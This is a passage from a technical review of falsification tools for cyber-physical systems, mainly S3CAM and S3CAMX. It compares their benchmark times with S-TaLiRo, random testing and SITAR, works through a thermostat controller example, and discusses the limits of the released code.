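| NAV-30, P | 1 | 200 | 3 | 24.9 | 5.0 |
| NAV-30, Q | 7 | 29 | 1 | 48.1 | 5.5 |
| NAV-30, R | 1 | 200 | 10 | 23.2 | 17.5 |
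| NAV-30, S | 108 | 4.6 | 3 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Idle speed | 70 | 3.7 | 2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Quadcopter | 40 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 8 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| Cardiac cell model | 7 | 1.8 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The means cover only successful runs, which makes S-TaLiRo look faster than it was. On idle speed, it appears slightly faster than scatter-and-simulate, but eight of its ten runs took the full hour without producing a result.

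Scatter-and-simulate had an advantage in this comparison because it used four threads and S-TaLiRo used one. Zutshi and colleagues measured a twofold speedup from the extra threads on the bouncing ball. Scatter-and-simulate was faster on 11 of the 13 properties where both tools always succeeded. If its times are doubled to allow for the threads, it is faster on seven and slower on six. The extra threads are a weaker explanation for the difference in success rates, because on seven of the eight properties where S-TaLiRo sometimes failed, even four times scatter-and-simulate's mean time is about half an hour or less.

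Random testing is a fairer comparison because it also used four threads. Some of the properties were not very hard for random testing, although Zutshi and colleagues say they focused on ones that are. On nine of the 21 properties, including idle speed, the quadcopter and target S, random testing would probably have found a violation sooner than scatter-and-simulate did. All nine had more than ten violations in 100,000 random runs. Scatter-and-simulate was faster on all ten properties that had fewer than ten violations. It was 40 times faster on target P, although that estimate rests on a single random hit. The method is therefore most useful when violations are very rare.

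S-TaLiRo did surprisingly badly compared with random testing. On a single thread, random testing should need at most about 15 minutes to find an idle speed violation, yet S-TaLiRo failed in eight of ten one-hour runs. Zutshi and colleagues suggest that S-TaLiRo depends too much on a good measure of distance. It also did poorly on the Lorenz system and the bouncing ball, which do not switch between modes, so distance between modes can't be the whole explanation. Zutshi and colleagues do not report S-TaLiRo's optimizer settings, so a poor setup could explain part of the difference.

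All the properties in the table also have known violations. For an artificial pancreas, Zutshi and colleagues searched for dangerously low glucose using data from 18 patients and reported results only for the one patient in whom they found it. The perfect score therefore does not show how often the tool misses a violation. Without the mode sequence that splicing relies on, the new method took five minutes on target P instead of 0.3 seconds.

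They also compared their tool with dReach, which analyzes the equations symbolically and can prove some systems safe. dReach timed out after an hour on every model except the cardiac one, which it solved in 33 seconds or 2.5 minutes, depending on the precision. Scatter-and-simulate took about 24 seconds on that model. The developers of dReach had published some of these models as benchmarks, but random simulation almost always found violations of the original properties, so Zutshi and colleagues made the benchmarks harder.

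### What the simulator has to allow

S3CAM can be used only with a simulator that can start from any state. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, credit the 2014 paper with making multiple shooting usable on black boxes. They class multiple shooting as a path-planning method, along with rapidly exploring random trees (RRTs), which grow a tree of real runs outwards from the initial state. Planning methods can reuse pieces of runs, while optimizers have to search over complete input signals, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

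An RRT can work without restarts because it can replay the inputs that led to any state in its tree. S3CAM can't do this because it picks its starting states at random within a cell, and no known inputs lead to them.

The requirement caused trouble even for S3CAM's developers. In 2016 Zutshi and colleagues tested the tool on a model of an engine's fuel control that included a variable delay. The state of a delay is the whole recent history of a signal, so they replaced the delay with a simple filter, whose state is a single number. Each restart in Simulink also added setup overhead, a serious burden for a method that runs many very short simulations. A later version of Simulink reduced this overhead.

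The requirement may rule out the method for larger simulators. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, give the driving simulator CARLA as an example. Their own method uses complete runs to look for unusual sequences of modes, and it needs no safety property. It skips inputs that lie between inputs already known to produce the same sequence. Across 16 navigation benchmarks, its better version needed about a sixth as many simulations on average as random sampling to find the same number of sequences, but on NAV-30 it needed only about 30% fewer.

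Some current methods use partial simulations but require less of the simulator. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, test a car with a neural-network controller by changing the obstacles on its track. A new obstacle doesn't affect the simulation until the car's sensor detects it, so they roll the simulation back to that moment and recompute only the rest. The simulator must be able to return to a state it has already visited, but it doesn't have to start from an arbitrary one.

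## S3CAMX: adding the controller's code to the search

S3CAM treats a control system as one black box, so it finds a rare branch in the control software only if a random sample triggers it. In 2016 Zutshi and colleagues published S3CAMX, which still samples the plant (the physical process under control) but analyzes the controller's C code directly. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers to get the exact condition for taking each path.

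### A thermostat that stops responding

Their example is a room with a heater that can be off, on normal heat or on fast heat. The room temperature x, in °F, follows

dx/dt = 0.5(u − x)

where u is 20 with the heater off, 70 on normal heat and 100 on fast heat. The thermostat's code runs every 0.2 seconds. It chooses fast heat below 66 °F, normal heat from 66 up to 70, and no heat at 70 or above. The room starts between 55 and 75 °F and must not fall below 52 °F within 10 seconds. (The room heats and cools far faster than a real one.)

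The code tries to prevent chattering, which is rapid switching between commands, by counting command changes. Once the count exceeds two, the code rejects any new command and repeats the previous one. The count resets to zero only after the heater has stayed on or stayed off for five consecutive runs of the code.

Suppose the code has just counted two changes, and the second one turned the heater off at 70 °F. At the next run the room is at 65.2 °F, so the code selects fast heat. This is a third change, so the code rejects it and leaves the heater off. The same thing happens at every run until the heater has been off for five runs, which takes a full second:

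| Seconds since the heater went off | Room temperature (°F) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 |
| 0.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.4 | 60.9 |
| 0.6 | 57.0 |
| 0.8 | 53.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.3 |

Zutshi and colleagues found that the failure occurs when the room starts between about 69.9 and 70.0 °F. The printed code lacks the line that updates the previous command, so readers can't work out the exact sequence of commands from such a start. Of 100,000 random runs, 45 fell below 52 °F, which suggests that the bad starting temperatures cover only about 0.009 of the 20 degrees allowed. S3CAMX found a bad starting temperature in about 9 seconds.

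### Exact for the code, approximate for the plant

Sankaranarayanan (2015), in *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, explained that the two parts are treated differently because the plant model is often only a coarse approximation of the real environment, whereas the software itself goes into the product. A rare behaviour that the search misses in the plant model may therefore never happen in reality, while a rare branch that it misses in the code may contain a real bug.

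Others had analyzed software and plant together before S3CAMX. Zutshi and colleagues credit Lerda, Kapinski and others with the first closed-loop falsification, which combined model checking of the software with simulation of the plant. *CLSE* (Majumdar, Saha and colleagues, 2012) executes both parts symbolically but requires a plant described by linear differential equations. S3CAMX needs only a simulator that can start from any plant state, so the plant can be nonlinear and can switch between modes.

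The plant model can be a neural network that predicts the next state from the current one. Zutshi and colleagues mention this possibility, but none of their seven test models uses one. A later survey by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan has a section on systems with neural networks, but that section cites other methods.

### One step of the search

Before the search starts, a tool called Pathcrawler splits the controller's code into all its possible paths. Each path has a condition for when it is taken and a rule for what it does. The thermostat's code has 26 paths. One of them applies when the room is between 66 and 70 °F, the previous command was normal heat, the count of changes is at most two, and the heater has not been on for five runs or off for five runs. Its rule is to add one to the count of "on" runs, set the count of "off" runs to zero, and return normal heat.

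A cell in S3CAMX covers a small range of plant states and control inputs. With each cell the tool stores a formula describing the internal states the controller may be in, such as the thermostat's counters and previous command. One step then covers one sampling period, the time between two runs of the code:

1. Draw random pairs of plant state and control input from the cell.
2. Simulate the plant from each pair for one sampling period, holding the input constant.
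3. Compute what the controller's sensors would read in each new state, and round the readings to cells.
4. For each path through the code, check whether any reading in those cells, combined with any stored controller state, satisfies the path's condition. Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions, does this check.
5. For each feasible path, take sample outputs from the solver. Combine them with the new plant states and round the results to get the next cells. Store the updated controller states with them.

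For the cell from 69.9 to 70.0 °F with the heater off, every sample is between 65.1 and 65.3 °F after 0.2 seconds, so the code selects fast heat. Whether it returns fast heat depends on the counters. If the stored formula allows counts of changes both below and above the limit, the solver finds both paths, and the search follows the room with the heater on and with it off.

The advantage over S3CAM comes from the fourth step. The solver considers every reading in a cell, so it can find a path that applies to only a millionth of the cell. But it may choose a reading that none of the simulated plant states produced. A chain of cells can therefore be impossible for the real system, so S3CAMX, like S3CAM, has to refine its cells until it finds a concrete violation.

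Pathcrawler and Z3 handle linear conditions in the controller's code efficiently but support only some nonlinear ones. Z3 did not support floating-point arithmetic at the time, so S3CAMX used exact real numbers and ignored rounding errors. Zutshi and colleagues say the approach could also catch programming errors such as division by zero, but left this for an extension of the tool.

### Keeping the constraints small

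Every run of the code adds conditions that link the new controller state to the earlier ones. With 26 paths per run, ten runs of the thermostat allow up to 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, sequences of paths. Most of these sequences are impossible, but the solver must still handle conditions that grow longer at every step. Zutshi and colleagues call this "constraint blowup".

They limit it with a setting called the history depth. After the chosen number of steps, the tool picks specific controller states that satisfy the accumulated conditions, deletes the conditions and continues from those states. The search can still find violations of any length.

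All the published tests used a history depth of 1. The tool therefore treated the code exactly only within a single run of the controller, and between runs it kept a sample of the possible controller states. This probably matters little for a thermostat with a few small counters, but it could matter more for a controller whose internal state takes many values, only a few of which lead to a failure. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan wrote in their survey that the solvers still limited how far the technique could scale.

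### Results on eleven properties

Zutshi and colleagues compared S3CAMX with S-TaLiRo, S3CAM and random testing. They ran each of the three tools ten times per property, with a one-hour limit per run, and gave every method a single thread. On each property, a tool either succeeded in all ten runs or failed in all ten. The table shows mean times in minutes. For random testing, the figure is again the total time divided by the number of violations found.

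| Property | Random testing, per violation | S-TaLiRo | S3CAM | S3CAMX | Path generation for S3CAMX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity integrator, x < 20 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Polarity integrator, x < 50 | 1.8 | 19.59 | 0.03 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Polarity integrator, x < 150 | None found | Timeout | 0.08 | 8.39 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Three rooms, one heater | 0.25 | 11.78 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1 |
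| DC motor | None found | Timeout | Timeout | 0.63 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.7 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.59 | 236 |
| Reference selection (three plants) | None found | Timeout | Timeout | 0.11 to 0.43 | 0 |
| Fuel control | 239 | 0.25 | 16.15 | 13.45 | 40 |

S3CAMX was the only tool that succeeded on all eleven properties. It was slower than S3CAM on five of the seven properties where both succeeded, even without counting the time for path generation.

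Path generation adds a lot of time for two of the controllers. The inverted pendulum has a fuzzy controller, which chooses its force from a five-by-five table of rules. Its 218 lines of code have 208 paths, and generating them took almost four hours. Without them, S3CAM found a violation in about two seconds. The number of paths is a poor predictor of the time needed, since the heating controller has 312 paths and took one minute. S3CAMX generates the paths only once per controller, so an engineer can reuse them to test many properties of the same code.

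The thermostat is a weak test of the method, because random testing would find a violation in about five seconds on average, compared with just under four for S3CAMX. Zutshi and colleagues describe S3CAMX as "an order of magnitude faster" than both other tools on this example, but in their table it is about four times as fast as S3CAM and eight times as fast as S-TaLiRo.

### A long walk in one direction

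The polarity integrator has a single state x, which goes up by 1 each second if the input is positive and down by 1 if it is negative. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems* (2015), with x starting at 0. The hardest property requires x to stay below 150 for 500 seconds.

With random inputs, x takes a random walk. After 500 steps its standard deviation is √500 ≈ 22.4, so 150 is about 6.7 standard deviations away. About one random run in 100 billion gets that far.

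S3CAM found a violation in about five seconds because it searches one step at a time. From any cell, half of the random inputs move x up, so ten samples all miss the upward move only about once in a thousand tries. To confirm the violation, the tool presumably reuses the inputs it recorded along the path, since new random ones would almost always fail. S3CAMX took about 100 times as long. The controller has only three paths, which sampling finds easily, so the solver added work without any benefit.

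S-TaLiRo's failure on this property depends heavily on its settings. A constant positive input takes x to 150 after 150 seconds, so with only constant inputs allowed, about half of all random choices would have falsified the property. Dreossi and colleagues ran S-TaLiRo with a separate input for each second, which gave it 500 numbers to adjust, and it also failed. Zutshi and colleagues do not report how many control points they used.

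They do write that RRT-REX, Dreossi and colleagues' tool, had similar difficulty. RRT-REX is an RRT method guided by robustness and by how well the tree covers the state space. In its developers' own tests, it found violations of all three limits, although finding one for the limit of 150 took about 38 minutes.

### Inputs that random sampling almost never finds

Reference selection is based on features of proprietary car controllers. It has eight inputs, each ranging from 0 to 100, and can fail only in a mode that requires four of them to be above 90 and the other four below 10. Each condition holds for a tenth of the input's range, so the chance of meeting all eight at random is 10⁻⁸. At the simulation speeds in the paper, random testing would take roughly seven to ten hours to trigger the mode once.

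Robustness gives little help with such a combined condition, but a solver can handle it easily. The condition for the path is a list of eight simple inequalities, which can be satisfied by setting four inputs to 95 and the others to 5, for example. S3CAMX found violations for all three plants in under half a minute each. Zutshi and colleagues had first moved the mode-selection logic into the controller, where the solver could analyze it. S3CAMX would not have had this advantage if the logic had been part of the plant.

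S3CAMX was also the only tool to succeed on the DC motor, where the search has to find a sequence of disturbances that brings the current and speed into a small unsafe region. Zutshi and colleagues chose the region to be very hard to reach at random. They credit symbolic execution, but the controller has only three paths, so S3CAMX is unlikely to have succeeded by finding a hidden branch. Solvers often return values at the ends of a permitted range, which uniform sampling rarely picks, and this may have produced stronger disturbances. Zutshi and colleagues do not report testing this explanation.

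### The Simulink fuel controller

The fuel controller, the most realistic model in the study, has to keep an engine's air-to-fuel ratio close to a target. The plant is a Simulink model with 170 blocks, and the controller has 243 lines of C code, which Zutshi and colleagues generated automatically from Simulink and then adjusted by hand. The search varied only three numbers: the engine speed, the frequency of the pedal movements, and their size.

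S-TaLiRo found a violation in 15 seconds. S3CAM took about 16 minutes, and S3CAMX took about 13 minutes plus 40 minutes to generate the paths. Zutshi and colleagues attribute the slower times to the connection between their Python tools and Matlab, and to Simulink's setup overhead.

The random-testing times support this explanation. Each random run took about 2.4 minutes, nearly ten times as long as S-TaLiRo's entire search. The controller runs every 0.01 seconds, so a 12-second run has 1,200 steps. If the tool called Simulink separately for each step, each call took about 0.12 seconds, most of which could well be overhead. The paper does not show how the tools would compare without that overhead.

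The same kind of connection may have slowed S-TaLiRo on the other models. S-TaLiRo runs in Matlab, but all the other plants were written in Python. According to the instructions published with *S3CAMX*, S-TaLiRo had to call those simulators from Matlab. Zutshi and colleagues do not say how much time these calls took, but any delay could help explain why S-TaLiRo was slower than random testing on four of the six properties where S-TaLiRo succeeded.

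### Finding rare modes with robustness

Three researchers at Toyota, two of whom also co-wrote the S3CAMX paper, had already tried to find such rare modes without looking at the code. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, 2015) describes their tool, SITAR, which still simulates whole runs and minimizes robustness. SITAR restricts each input to a few values at a few points in time, which leaves a finite number of input signals.

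The tool starts from one of these signals and simulates some of its neighbours, which differ from it by one small change. It usually moves to a neighbour with lower robustness, but sometimes accepts a worse one. It keeps a tabu list of signals it has already tried to avoid repeating them. When progress stops, it restarts from a new random signal. If the whole search fails, it can add more values or time points and try again.

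SITAR found a violation on a version of the reference selection model in 50 seconds, using 233 simulations. Deshmukh and colleagues allowed each of the eight inputs to be 0, 10, 90 or 100, so the grid included the thresholds of the dangerous mode. They argue that engineers can easily supply such knowledge. With evenly spaced values, SITAR took 241 seconds and 2,058 simulations. S-TaLiRo found no violation with either 1,000 or 3,000 simulations.

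Much of the improvement probably comes from using a coarse grid that includes the ends of each range. If one of four allowed values satisfies each condition, a random choice satisfies all eight once in 4⁸ = 65,536 tries, instead of once in 100 million. SITAR needed far fewer simulations than that, so either robustness helped guide the search or the result was luck. Deshmukh and colleagues report only one result for each setting.

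On the fuel controller, both tools found violations of all three limits tested on the air-fuel ratio, and S-TaLiRo was faster on two. The S3CAMX paper does not compare S3CAMX with SITAR, so there is no direct test of whether reading the code works better than a coarse grid. The published times for reference selection are also hard to compare, because SITAR's version has a ninth input and runs for 10 seconds instead of 2.

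### The released code

Zutshi published the code for both S3CAM and S3CAMX on GitHub, along with the test models. According to its instructions, S3CAMX needs Python 2.7, Z3, path files from Pathcrawler and, for the fuel controller, Matlab R2015b or later. Reproducing the comparisons also requires S-TaLiRo 1.6. The developers tested the package on Ubuntu 12.04 and 14.04.

The instructions recommend a precompiled version that avoids most of the installation work, but in November 2025 they still listed it as "not yet available". Support for Python 2.7 ended in 2020, so anyone who wants to repeat the 2016 experiments has to recreate an old software environment or update the code.
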